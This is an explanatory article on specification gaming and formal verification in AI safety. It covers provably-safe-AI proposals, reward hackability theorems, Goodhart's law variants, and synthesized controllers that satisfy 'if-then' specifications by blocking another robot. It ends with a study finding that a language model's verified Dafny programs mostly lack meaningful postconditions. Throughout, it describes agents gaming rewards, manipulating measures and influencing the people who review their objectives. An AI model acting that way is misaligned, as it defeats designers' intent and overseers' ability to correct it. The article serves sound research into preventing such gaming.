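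One proposal for accounting for people is to describe a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to cover all of them, so nobody has to predict what a particular person will do. This could work for a robot that must stay clear of anyone who walks into its workspace. But a chatbot's users could misuse almost any answer, so a verifier that had to cover every possible behaviour might approve very little.

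Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out plans dangerous enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a planner needs to predict only the course of events it is steering and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to cover every course events might take. The planner's model may also exist only inside a neural network, in a form people can't audit.

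### Verifying the actual system

Existing verifiers can only handle networks far smaller than a language model. Proponents suggest several ways around this limit. The verifier can check each of the agent's outputs before it affects the world, without anyone having to explain how the network works. AI systems may also do much of the proving. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so people don't need to trust the system that found it.

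Another option is to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. A talk by a proponent, *Provably Safe AI*, describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm a network had learned for addition and wrote it as Python code. The researchers then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the extracted code, so users get the guarantee only if they run that code instead of the network.

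Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but sees little evidence that it will soon help as much with models and specifications. He also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A physical device may have defects or a hidden back door, and a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which program is answering. Dalrymple and colleagues propose tamper-resistant hardware built from simple components with their own proofs. Dickson thinks people would still need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

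The argument is valid if "safe" means "satisfies the specification according to the model", and a verifier can prove that some systems are safe in this sense. Concluding that people will be safe also requires that the specification capture what matters and that the model be accurate enough, and no verifier can prove either.

### From guaranteed agents to verified software

Dalrymple pursued these ideas as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. His programme, Safeguarded AI, changed direction in 2025. In an interview published that November (ARIA, 2025), he explains that the programme had called off the selection process for its machine-learning part. It was also widening its work on tools, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to include verifying software and hardware. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded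 AI programme thesis v2*, is that AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can verify it. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, the tools will be applied first to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role.

In January 2026, he told the *Guardian* that people cannot assume advanced AI systems are reliable, according to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He said the science for that is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure", and that the next best thing is to control and mitigate the downsides. This is a judgment about timing and does not refute the argument itself.

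The new direction is close to what critics had already accepted. Dickson recommends verifying the code of powerful AI systems, but denies that this would guarantee good behaviour in the world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes the biological proposals as wildly beyond the state of the art. Its speaker broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Software suits formal verification because its inputs and outputs are already symbols, so the model has to include much less of the world.

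### Human values as a legacy system

Chlipala has a different worry about the safety property. He thinks human values resemble a complex "legacy system", which is an old program that programmers have to keep working with, however hard it is to understand. His reason is that people evolved without any pressure to make their values easy to express in computer code.

A complicated specification complicates everything that depends on it. The implementation needs code for each concern, and the proof may have to cover every pair of concerns that could interact. Going from 20 concerns to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 190 to 19,900.

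His remedy is to verify a larger system whose top-level specification is simpler. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, he illustrates this with two of his own projects. One is an internet-controlled lightbulb, with a single proof covering all its digital parts, from the program down to the processor. The other is a garage-door opener that only the holder of a private key can operate, with a proof about its software.

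The specifications between the layers of such systems can be long. A programming language's definition may fill a book, even when the program's specification fits on a page. Suppose a program reads the 101st item of a list of 100. The programmers assume this returns a harmless default value, but the developers of the compiler, which translates the program for the processor, treat it as an error after which anything may happen. If each group proves its own part correct under its own assumptions, both proofs succeed, but the combination can still fail. A single proof of the whole stack could not be completed. If a complete proof does succeed, any mistake left in the language definition does not affect the top-level property, so an auditor needs to read only the top and bottom specifications.

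Chlipala suggests that alignment might work the same way. An AI system could build its own detailed models of people, and a proof could show that these models serve some simpler goal. Nobody would then have to audit a description of human values, and the top-level specification might not even mention humans. He thinks this is worth trying but says people may not be clever enough to find such a specification.

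For some components, the remedy already carries over to the physical world. Seshia and colleagues' braking formula replaces "recognises pedestrians" with "keeps its distance". This requirement on the whole system is simpler because detecting pedestrians is only a means of avoiding collisions. For a medical chatbot, however, "the patient does well" is harder to specify than "the advice agrees with the textbook". Human welfare is usually the larger system's purpose, so there may be no simpler purpose to specify instead.

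A top-level goal that omits people creates another difficulty. The owner of the garage cares about the language only as a means of controlling the door, so a flaw in the language definition is harmless if the top-level property still holds. But a flaw in the system's model of human welfare could be a disaster for people even if the system achieved its top-level goal. Ruling this out would require a proof that achieving the goal also makes people's lives go well, and that theorem needs a formal statement of what it is for a life to go well. Chlipala, who also questions whether people should be at the centre of the specification, could answer that they should not be. But then the remedy no longer gives developers what most of them want from alignment.

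The bottom layer of the stack is also harder to specify for an agent than for a processor, whose designers can describe exactly how its circuits should behave. Nobody has fully described the surroundings that an agent in the world acts on. Chlipala acknowledges that existing proofs of computing stacks assume perfect knowledge of the layer below, which real-world agents won't have.

The remedy transfers best to requirements like the garage door's. The company with the purchasing agent could verify that its whole payment system never releases money without a signature from the manager's private key. It could do this without defining a good purchase or understanding the agent's network. The proof would protect the company from unsigned payments, but not from an agent that persuades the manager to sign for something useless.

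## When a specification can be gamed: the general conditions

A specification can be gamed if it accepts some behaviour that its author did not intend and that the agent is able to produce.

### Accepted but not intended

Let A be the set of trajectories that a pass/fail specification accepts, I the set that its author would be happy with, and B the set that the agent can produce. The agent can game the specification exactly when

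(A ∩ B) \ I ≠ ∅

A specification can be gamed when the agent can produce at least one trajectory that the specification accepts but its author would not be happy with. This condition follows from the definition of specification gaming. It determines only whether gaming is possible, since a particular agent may never find such a trajectory.

Suppose a company wants 50 chairs that its staff can work in all day, and tells its purchasing agent to buy 50 chairs for at most £5,000. The table shows four orders within that budget and whether each one satisfies the rule, first as written and then with one extra clause.

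| Order | Intended? | Original rule | Plus "adjustable height" | Plus "two-year guarantee" | Plus "ten-year guarantee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolls' house chairs | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Folding chairs | No | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Used office chairs | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| New office chairs | Yes | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

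Requiring adjustable height happens to separate the good orders from the bad ones. The two-year guarantee blocks both bad orders, but it also blocks the used office chairs, which would have been fine. If no chair in this price range has a ten-year guarantee, the last version leaves the agent nothing to buy.

Adding a requirement to a pass/fail specification can't open a new loophole, because the specification will never accept anything it previously rejected. But existing loopholes can remain. If a company ordering 50 office chairs adds a requirement that their height be adjustable, the specification would still accept 50 chairs with broken wheels. The company can't find every such gap by listing all possible orders in advance.

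The company can also restrict what the agent can do. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that exploit glitches or omissions in their environment. Designers generally have to rewrite a flawed reward, but they can usually fix a glitch by repairing the environment. If the company let its agent buy only from an office furniture catalogue, the agent couldn't buy dolls' house chairs, even though the written rule would still accept them. The paper calls the boundary between the two categories fuzzy, because the reward and the environment's constraints together specify the task.

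### Rankings that disagree

A reward does not accept or reject policies but ranks them by expected return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent actually gets. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

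J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A reward function is hackable if an agent can get more reward by switching from one policy to another that leaves the designer worse off. If there is no such pair of policies, the agent's reward function and the designer's true reward function are unhackable relative to each other. They may still differ, because one can treat two policies as equal when the other ranks one higher.

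Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more proxy reward (1) than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0), although the owner values the attic less (1) than the other two rooms together (2). These rewards are therefore hackable. If the owner instead gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable, provided the robot follows a fixed plan that either includes a room or leaves it out. Switching to a plan with a higher proxy reward gains the owner at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

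This no longer works if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, so both its proxy return and its true return are 0.6 a day. Another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. Its proxy return is only 0.5, but its true return is 1.5. The same reversal can occur between two nearly perfect robots:

| Share of days on which the robot cleans each room | Proxy return | True return |
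|---|---|---|
| Attic 100%, bedroom 100%, kitchen 90% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Attic 99%, bedroom 100%, kitchen 100% | 1.99 | 2.99 |

Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank those policies identically or one reward is trivial, giving every policy the same return. A stochastic policy is one that may choose actions at random. The same result holds if we consider only policies with close to the highest possible return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

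The reason is that an expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there on average, with later occasions discounted. Small changes to a stochastic policy's action probabilities can shift these frequencies a little in any direction the environment allows. Some small shift will raise the sum for one reward and lower it for the other, unless the two sums always rise and fall together.

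Skalse and colleagues showed that with a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward has a second reward that is unhackable with respect to it, is not trivial and ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof used without stating, which is that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. For example, the visit frequencies of only two policies always lie on one line. A second reward can then only rank the two policies the same way, rank them the opposite way or treat them as equal, so none meets all three requirements.

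The 2026 paper also extends the theorem to agents that plan with a model of their environment. Even if the reward is perfect, there are always two stochastic policies of which one is better in the model and the other is better in reality, unless the model gives the correct ranking of all policies or all policies are equally good in either the model or reality. The paper also limits how large this disagreement can be. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 0.001, and the discount factor is at most 0.969, which amounts to planning about 32 steps ahead. Then no policy can beat another by more than 1 point in the model and lose to it by more than 1 point in reality.

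A reward can be hackable even if the agent never exploits it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never produce. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would have a low proxy return and a very high true return, but nobody expects dishwashing training to produce such a robot.

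*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true return than some reference policy, such as the way someone cleans the house now. If the proxy gives no reward for the kitchen, the robot's best policy may be to clean only the attic and bedroom, for a true return of 2. That is higher than the return from a person who cleans each room half the time (1.5), but lower than the return from one who cleans every room nine days out of ten (2.7), so the proxy is hackable only relative to the second person.

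### What the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The authors prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the agent could still trade some of it for more reward.

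For example, suppose an agent divides a town's budget of 10 between buses (a) and parks (b), and is rewarded only for a. The value to residents is √a + √b, so each extra unit spent on either one does less good than the one before. The last column gives the value in another town, where every unit does the same amount of good.

| Buses, parks | Reward | Value, √a + √b | Value, a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
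| (4, 4) | 4 | 4.00 | 8 |
| (6, 4) | 6 | 4.45 | 10 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 4.24 | 10 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 | 10 |

The agent first spends the two unused units on buses, which helps the residents. After that, it can only pay for more buses by taking money from parks. In the first town, the value then falls while the reward keeps rising, but in the second, leaving parks out of the reward does no harm.

The parks budget can't fall below zero, so the value in the first town never falls below 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave two conditions for the loss to have no limit. One is, roughly, that any change to the world becomes either impossible or very bad if taken far enough. This condition fails if a unit of one attribute can always replace a unit of another at no loss, as in the second town. The other condition is that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

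They propose two kinds of remedy. One is to require the agent to leave unmentioned attributes as they are, in which case it stops at (6, 4). The other is to keep changing the reward. If the town rewards buses until a reaches 5 and then parks until b reaches 5, it gets the highest possible value, 4.47. In general, regular updates can guarantee an improvement if people reward whatever currently matters most and the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

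### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart, the mildest variant, comes from random error. Suppose a test measures the quality of policies with an error that varies as much as quality itself, and both follow a bell curve. A policy that scores 4 points above average can then be expected to be only 2 points better than average, because selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, since a higher score still indicates a better policy on average.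 *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because a designer can use statistics to allow for the error.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches conditions where the earlier relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Value in the town rose with spending on buses until the spare money ran out. Someone who had only seen budgets with money to spare would have had no warning of the change. Similarly, the height of a block's bottom face was a good sign of grasping until a robot arm turned the block over.

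The agent can also change the measure directly, as when a teacher raises pupils' recorded test scores without teaching them anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and class it as a form of causal Goodhart. Their adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. An agent rewarded for a measure has the same incentive as the breeders.

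Researchers have recently worked out how much damage strong optimisation does when errors follow different patterns. They write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G on average among options with ever higher M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the answer depends on how common extremely large errors are. If they are far more common than under a bell curve, the error is called heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and distinguished these outcomes:

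| Outcome | What happens to the goal as selection gets stronger | A case where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | It keeps rising, though the proxy becomes less informative | Goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more |
| Weak | It stays below some limit short of its maximum | The error is heavy-tailed and independent, and the goal is not heavy-tailed |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum | The error is heavy-tailed, and large errors tend to go with low values of the goal |

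In the benign case, suppose the goal has variance 2, the error has variance 1, and the two are independent. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the goal then averages about two thirds of m, so raising the threshold continues to raise that average.

In their example of the strong case, the goal averages 1 before any selection. If the chance that the error exceeds x falls as 1/x², the goal averages only about 0.0001 among options that score above 100. If the chance falls faster, as 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. Very large errors are rarer in the second version, but selection does more damage because of how the example links errors to low values of the goal. A designer therefore needs to know both how large the error can get and how it relates to the goal, but usually can't observe either.

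### Does enough optimisation defeat any incomplete specification?

These results suggest a general argument that strong enough optimisation will defeat any incomplete specification. It needs five premises:

1. The specification omits or misdescribes something its author cares about.
2. The agent can get a better score, or still pass, by making that thing worse.
3. Stronger optimisation makes the agent more likely to do so.
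4. Beyond some point, the harm outweighs whatever else the agent achieves.
5. Nobody stops the agent or changes the specification before that point.

Specifications for broad tasks are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares them with contracts between people. An ideal contract would state what to do in every possible situation, but real contracts are usually incomplete, and may have to be.

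However, an incomplete specification isn't always harmful. An SQL query may not specify the order of its results, but many users don't care about the order. In the town where buses and parks are equally valuable, the agent can sacrifice the parks completely without making anyone worse off. And in the benign case of Goodhart's law, the proxy is wrong about almost every option but still leads to better results. The argument therefore applies only where the agent can trade away something important and each further loss does more harm than the last.

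Stronger optimisation does make loopholes easier to find. Suppose that one in every 10,000 candidate behaviours exploits a loophole, and that these behaviours score higher than all others. An agent that tries k random candidates and picks the best one finds a loophole with probability

1 − 0.9999ᵏ

This is about 1% for 100 candidates, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.99% for 100,000.

One response is to limit optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in experiments across a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect proxy past a critical point often reduced true performance. Stopping before that point would avoid the harm. But in the town, the reward rises steadily through 6, so someone who sees only the reward can't tell when to stop.

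Skalse and colleagues mention another option, a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of behaviours that people already trust, rather than always taking the best one. If one in 10,000 of the trusted behaviours exploits a loophole, the chance of picking one is at most 0.0001 / 0.01, or 1%, however precisely the agent can rank them. However, the agent usually misses the best legitimate behaviour, and the method depends on loopholes being rare among the trusted behaviours. Limiting optimisation would probably not have prevented the flipped block, because trial and error produces one sooner than a stack.

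Designers can also make the agent uncertain about its objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a set of plausible rewards, those that correlate well enough with the true one, instead of a single fixed proxy. In the first town, designers might tell the agent that residents may care only about buses or only about parks, and that it should do as well as possible in the worse case. It would spend 5 on each and reach the best value, 4.47, even though neither reward is correct. But the set of plausible rewards is also a specification and can be incomplete. This one includes parks only because someone thought of them.

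### Where the kind of specification matters

The trade-offs and the harm they cause are the same for declarative and procedural specifications. The hackability theorem compares two rankings of policies, so it applies whether a designer wrote the proxy as a formula or trained it on people's judgements.

Declarative and procedural specifications are incomplete in different ways. A declarative specification can lack a clause, and anyone who notices can suggest adding it. A reward model trained on staff choices gives every answer a score, so people can't find its gaps by looking for a missing clause.

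Stronger optimisation can find more loopholes only if the agent has choices to make. A robot arm that carries out "grasp, lift, place, release" exactly as written has no choices, though the result may still be useless. If designers instead reward the arm for completing the steps, it can search for easier ways to complete them. Pass/fail conditions in either kind of specification also reduce the incentive to keep optimising. An agent that only has to spend at least 6 on buses has no reason to go on to 10, although 10 would also pass.

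A procedure can help most by letting people correct the objective. When a town regularly reviews what it rewards, the objective is procedural because it is whatever people chose at the last review. The residents can then respond to a loss that nobody foresaw. A written formula stays the same until someone rewrites it, and a reward model stays the same once its training ends. But reviews also give the agent a chance to influence the people who choose the objective. If the agent can make the parks look well kept on review day, the town may see no reason to change the reward.

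## How formal declarative specifications are gamed

A system can game a specification without learning anything. In reactive synthesis, a person writes a logical specification and a software tool builds a controller that provably meets it. No training takes place, so goal misgeneralization can't explain a controller that does something its designer did not want. The fault is in the specification, unless the tool has a bug.

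### Making the assumption false

Hardly any controller can succeed in all circumstances, so designers usually state what it may take for granted. The specification then has the form

assumption → guarantee

An "if-then" statement is also true when its "if" part is false. A controller can therefore satisfy a specification of this form either by delivering the guarantee or by making the assumption false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners that the team will win if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning the match or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

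Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers of the second sort. In their example, two robots move in a maze of three columns and two rows, and each has two cells it must keep revisiting forever. The designer controls only one robot.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Goal of the controlled robot | Passage | Goal of the other robot |
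| Lower row | Goal and starting cell of the other robot | Passage | Goal and starting cell of the controlled robot |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so the robots can only move between rows through the middle. In each round, the other robot moves first, then the controlled robot sees the other's position and moves. Each can move at most one step, and only into a free cell.

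If the other robot stopped in the middle forever, the controlled robot could never reach its upper goal. The designer therefore assumes that the other robot keeps visiting both of its own goals, and so always clears the passage eventually. The guarantee is that the controlled robot keeps visiting both of its goals.

The designer had a controller like this in mind:

1. Wait in the lower right cell until the other robot has moved through the middle to the upper row.
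2. Move to the lower middle cell and wait until the other robot reaches the upper right.
3. Move up, then left to the goal.
4. Return in the same way once the other robot has gone back down.

Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to a synthesis tool called slugs, which produced a different strategy. If the other robot goes to the upper row, the controlled robot moves to the lower left cell and stays there, so the other robot can never visit that goal again. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, the controlled robot moves into the passage and stays there, shutting the other robot in its corner. In both cases the assumption is false, so the "if-then" statement is true even though the controlled robot never reaches its own goal in the upper left.

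The standard algorithm ranks the possible situations by how the controller can win from them. A situation counts as winning if the controlled robot can force its way to a goal or keep the other robot away from one, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Although the algorithm doesn't search for ways to obstruct the other robot, it returned a blocking controller for every size of this maze that Majumdar and colleagues tried.

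### Keeping the assumption possible

Their remedy is an extra requirement, which they call non-conflictingness. At every moment, whatever has happened so far, the other robot must still have some way to meet its assumption. Let T be the set of trajectories that can occur with a given controller, and M the set of trajectories that meet the assumption. If pfx stands for all the finite beginnings of a set of trajectories, the requirement is

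pfx(T) = pfx(T ∩ M)

The condition requires that, from every point the robots reach, there is some continuation in which the other robot keeps visiting both its goals. The slugs controller fails this condition as soon as the controlled robot has parked.

No condition on single trajectories can express this, so no rewording of the LTL formula would capture it. Suppose the other robot moves to the upper middle cell and never leaves it, while the controlled robot stands in the lower middle cell. With the intended controller, the controlled robot is waiting for the other robot to move on, and would then make way for it. A bad controller might keep the controlled robot in the passage whatever happens, so that the other robot could never get back down. Both controllers can produce the same trajectory, but they differ in what the controlled robot would do if the other robot moved on. The requirement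 is therefore a hyperproperty, which is a condition on the set of trajectories a controller can produce.

A modified algorithm can still build controllers that meet the requirement. In theory, the number of steps it needs grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as for the standard algorithm. In practice it was slower, and its controllers were much larger. (A controller's states are the different situations that it tells apart.)

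| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | With the extra requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

Much of the difference in controller size arises because one controller completes the task and the other only has to park its robot. Majumdar and colleagues also tried a version in which the other robot could move two steps at a time and jump over the controlled robot, which therefore could not block it. For the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm then produced a controller with 3,926 states, and the new algorithm produced one with 6,000.

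The requirement also has a loophole, because it is met as long as some continuation exists, even if the other robot can't follow that continuation for reasons the model leaves out. For instance, if that robot has to recharge in the lower left before going to the upper right, the intended controller can still get in its way.

### Other remedies

Bloem and colleagues reviewed earlier ways of handling assumptions and described the problem with a table of payoffs, in which only their ranking matters. The first column corresponds to the plain "if-then" statement, and the second to a designer who wants the two sides to cooperate.

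| Outcome | Plain "if-then" | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption and guarantee both hold | 1 | 1 |
| Only the guarantee holds | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumption holds | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 0 |

In the maze, the slugs controller produces the last outcome, which is as good as any other under the plain statement but the worst for the cooperative designer.

One remedy forbids the controller to break a rule before the environment has broken one. Suppose a specification assumes that users keep making requests forever and never repeat a request until the controller grants it, and requires the controller to grant each request at the next step. A controller that never grants anything forces users to break one of these assumptions, because they must eventually either repeat an ungranted request or stop making requests. The remedy rules this out, because the controller misses its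 deadline before any user has broken an assumption. But if the controller only has to grant each request eventually, there is no particular moment at which it breaks its guarantee, so the remedy no longer stops it from granting nothing. The goals in the maze also have no deadline.

Designers can also check beforehand that the environment can meet its assumption whatever the controller does. This makes the trick impossible, but it is a strong condition. The maze does not satisfy it, because either robot can always block the other.

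Another approach, assume-guarantee synthesis, builds the two sides together. Each side must work with any replacement for the other that meets the other's specification. Sometimes no such pair exists, even though two particular controllers would work well together. Approaches based on rationality instead rely on each side pursuing its own goal, so they can fail if the other side changes its behaviour without gaining anything by it.

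Bloem and colleagues wanted a controller to do four things: deliver its guarantee when the assumption holds, do as well as it can when the assumption fails, keep trying when success isn't certain, and help the environment meet the assumption. They concluded that none of the approaches they considered did all four. The second requirement matters even if nobody forces the assumption to fail. An air traffic system that assumes fewer than 100 planes could satisfy a plain "if-then" specification by ignoring every plane once there are 100 or more.

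Designers sometimes give too much away in the assumption itself. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, describe a system that must eventually grant every request but may not give a grant in the step after it receives a cancel signal. Nobody can build it, because a user who sends the cancel signal all the time prevents all grants. The designer could assume that users never cancel, but a system built on that assumption would simply ignore the cancel signal. A milder assumption is enough:

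G (request → X F (¬cancel ∨ grant))

After each request, there must eventually be a moment without a cancel signal, unless a grant comes first. Chatterjee and colleagues developed a method for computing assumptions automatically. They require that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does, and they want the assumption to restrict the environment as little as possible. Sometimes there is no single least restrictive assumption, so someone still has to choose among several.

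### Vacuity

Engineers met a related problem, vacuous satisfaction, in model checking, where a tool checks whether all possible trajectories of an existing design satisfy a formula. Seshia and colleagues' braking formula requires a car to keep its distance from every object whenever it is moving. A car that never moves satisfies it, because the "if" part (the car is moving) is never true and so the formula places no requirement on the car.

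A tool can test for vacuity by strengthening the formula and checking the design again. If the design also satisfies the stronger formula "the car never moves", it satisfies the original trivially, because the car stays still. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) defines non-vacuous satisfaction as satisfying the specification but no strengthened version of it.

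The vacuity check would also catch the slugs controller. That controller satisfies "if the other robot keeps visiting its goals, so does the controlled robot", but it also satisfies the stronger statement "the other robot does not keep visiting its goals". A different controller could pass the check by making the controlled robot cooperate if the other robot sets off at once, and shut it in otherwise. The other robot would then keep visiting its goals in some trajectories, so the stronger statement would be false. Non-conflictingness would still rule this controller out, because it requires that the other robot can still keep visiting its goals after every possible beginning of a trajectory.

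A system can also satisfy a formula vacuously without making anything impossible. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an arbiter, a component that decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. The specification requires that the two never have access at the same time and that every request eventually be granted. An arbiter that ignores all requests and alternates between the two processes satisfies it. A vacuity check flags this arbiter because it also satisfies the stronger statement that each process gets access again and again, whether or not the process requests it.

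Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Many junctions have traffic lights that work the same way, on a fixed cycle. Kress-Gazit and Torfah think it is clear in their example that grants should follow requests, but they point out that nobody can formally define the completeness of a specification, because it depends on the designer's intent.

They suggest replacing "if there is a request, there will eventually be a grant" with "if and only if":

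G (r ↔ F g)

Here r is a request and g is a grant. Read literally, this formula is too strong. If there is no request at the first step, it forbids any grant from then on, but if a request arrives at the second step, it also requires a grant, and no arbiter can satisfy both conditions. The designer presumably wants to forbid grants to a process that has no outstanding request, which takes a longer formula that tracks earlier events. Repairing a formula can easily change its meaning in ways the writer doesn't notice.

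Coverage analysis changes one output in one state of the finished system and checks whether the specification is still satisfied. If it is, the specification didn't determine that output, and the synthesis tool chose it. However, coverage analysis doesn't necessarily expose the arbiter that ignores requests. Taking away the first process's turn would leave its requests unanswered and violate the specification, so that turn counts as covered.

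### Gaming the labels

Even a perfect formula depends on its labelling function. Training rewards an agent when the labels satisfy the formula, but the designer cares whether the labelled statements are true.

The flipped Duplo block is an example of this, although Popov and colleagues used a reward rather than a formula. Suppose they had written F held, "the arm eventually holds the block", and judged "held" by the height of the block's bottom face. The formula would have stated the goal correctly, but the arm could have satisfied it by flipping the block.

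The harm from a labelling error depends on the temporal operator applied to the label. A single false positive satisfies an "eventually" formula such as F delivered. Suppose a camera system wrongly reports "delivered" in one frame in 1,000, independently each time. The chance of at least one false report in 1,000 frames is about 63%, so a robot that wanders long enough will probably satisfy the formula without delivering anything. "Eventually always delivered" is harder to satisfy by accident, because the false reports would have to continue forever.

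A robot can break a prohibition such as "never enter a fire square" undetected only if the classifier misses the violation in every frame. If the classifier misses 5% of frames that show fire, independently each time, a robot that spends ten frames in the fire goes undetected with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But errors often have a common cause. If the classifier misses fire because smoke sometimes covers the lens, all ten frames may be unreadable together, and the probability is then closer to 5%.

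Training makes an agent more likely to rely on the classifier's errors. An agent rewarded whenever the classifier reports success will recreate whatever triggered the report, such as an unusual camera angle or a shadow that looks like a parcel. The classifier's error rate on ordinary images may therefore be far lower than its error rate on the images the agent produces. A proof of local robustness doesn't rule out such errors, because it covers only images close to those a person has labelled.

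Designers can make a label harder to game by measuring the event it describes instead of a sign of that event. For example, a simulator can report contact between the fingers and the block, and a courier's customer can enter a code when the package arrives. Adding a second kind of sensor also helps, as long as no single trick fools both.

### Proofs that prove very little

Language models can now write programs together with machine-checked proofs. Dafny is a common language for this, and its verifier checks each function against its preconditions and postconditions. Labels are less of a problem for software, but a proof may establish almost nothing if the model also writes the specification.

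Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens. They reproduced a method by Li and colleagues in which a language model writes a Dafny program, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem. For each program the verifier accepted, they checked whether it had any postconditions, and whether any of them mentioned a condition or function defined in the separate specification file.

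| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The verifier still checked that these programs would finish and that each operation was legitimate, but it checked nothing about their answers. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' illustrations, a function should return the largest number in a list. The specification file contains a good definition of "largest", but the function never refers to it, so the verifier would accept the function whatever it returned.

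Most of the HumanEval programs were probably correct, since 92.6% of the attempts passed the basic tests, but the verifier's acceptance was not evidence that they were.

The second check also has acknowledged limits. For a program that doubles a number, the postcondition "the result equals 2x" is a complete specification, but it fails the check because it does not use a name from the specification file. A postcondition that uses such a name passes even if the name stands for a condition that is always true. The figures in the last column therefore measure whether programs follow a convention, and some programs that fail may have good specifications. A much larger share of programs have no postcondition at all, which is harder to justify.

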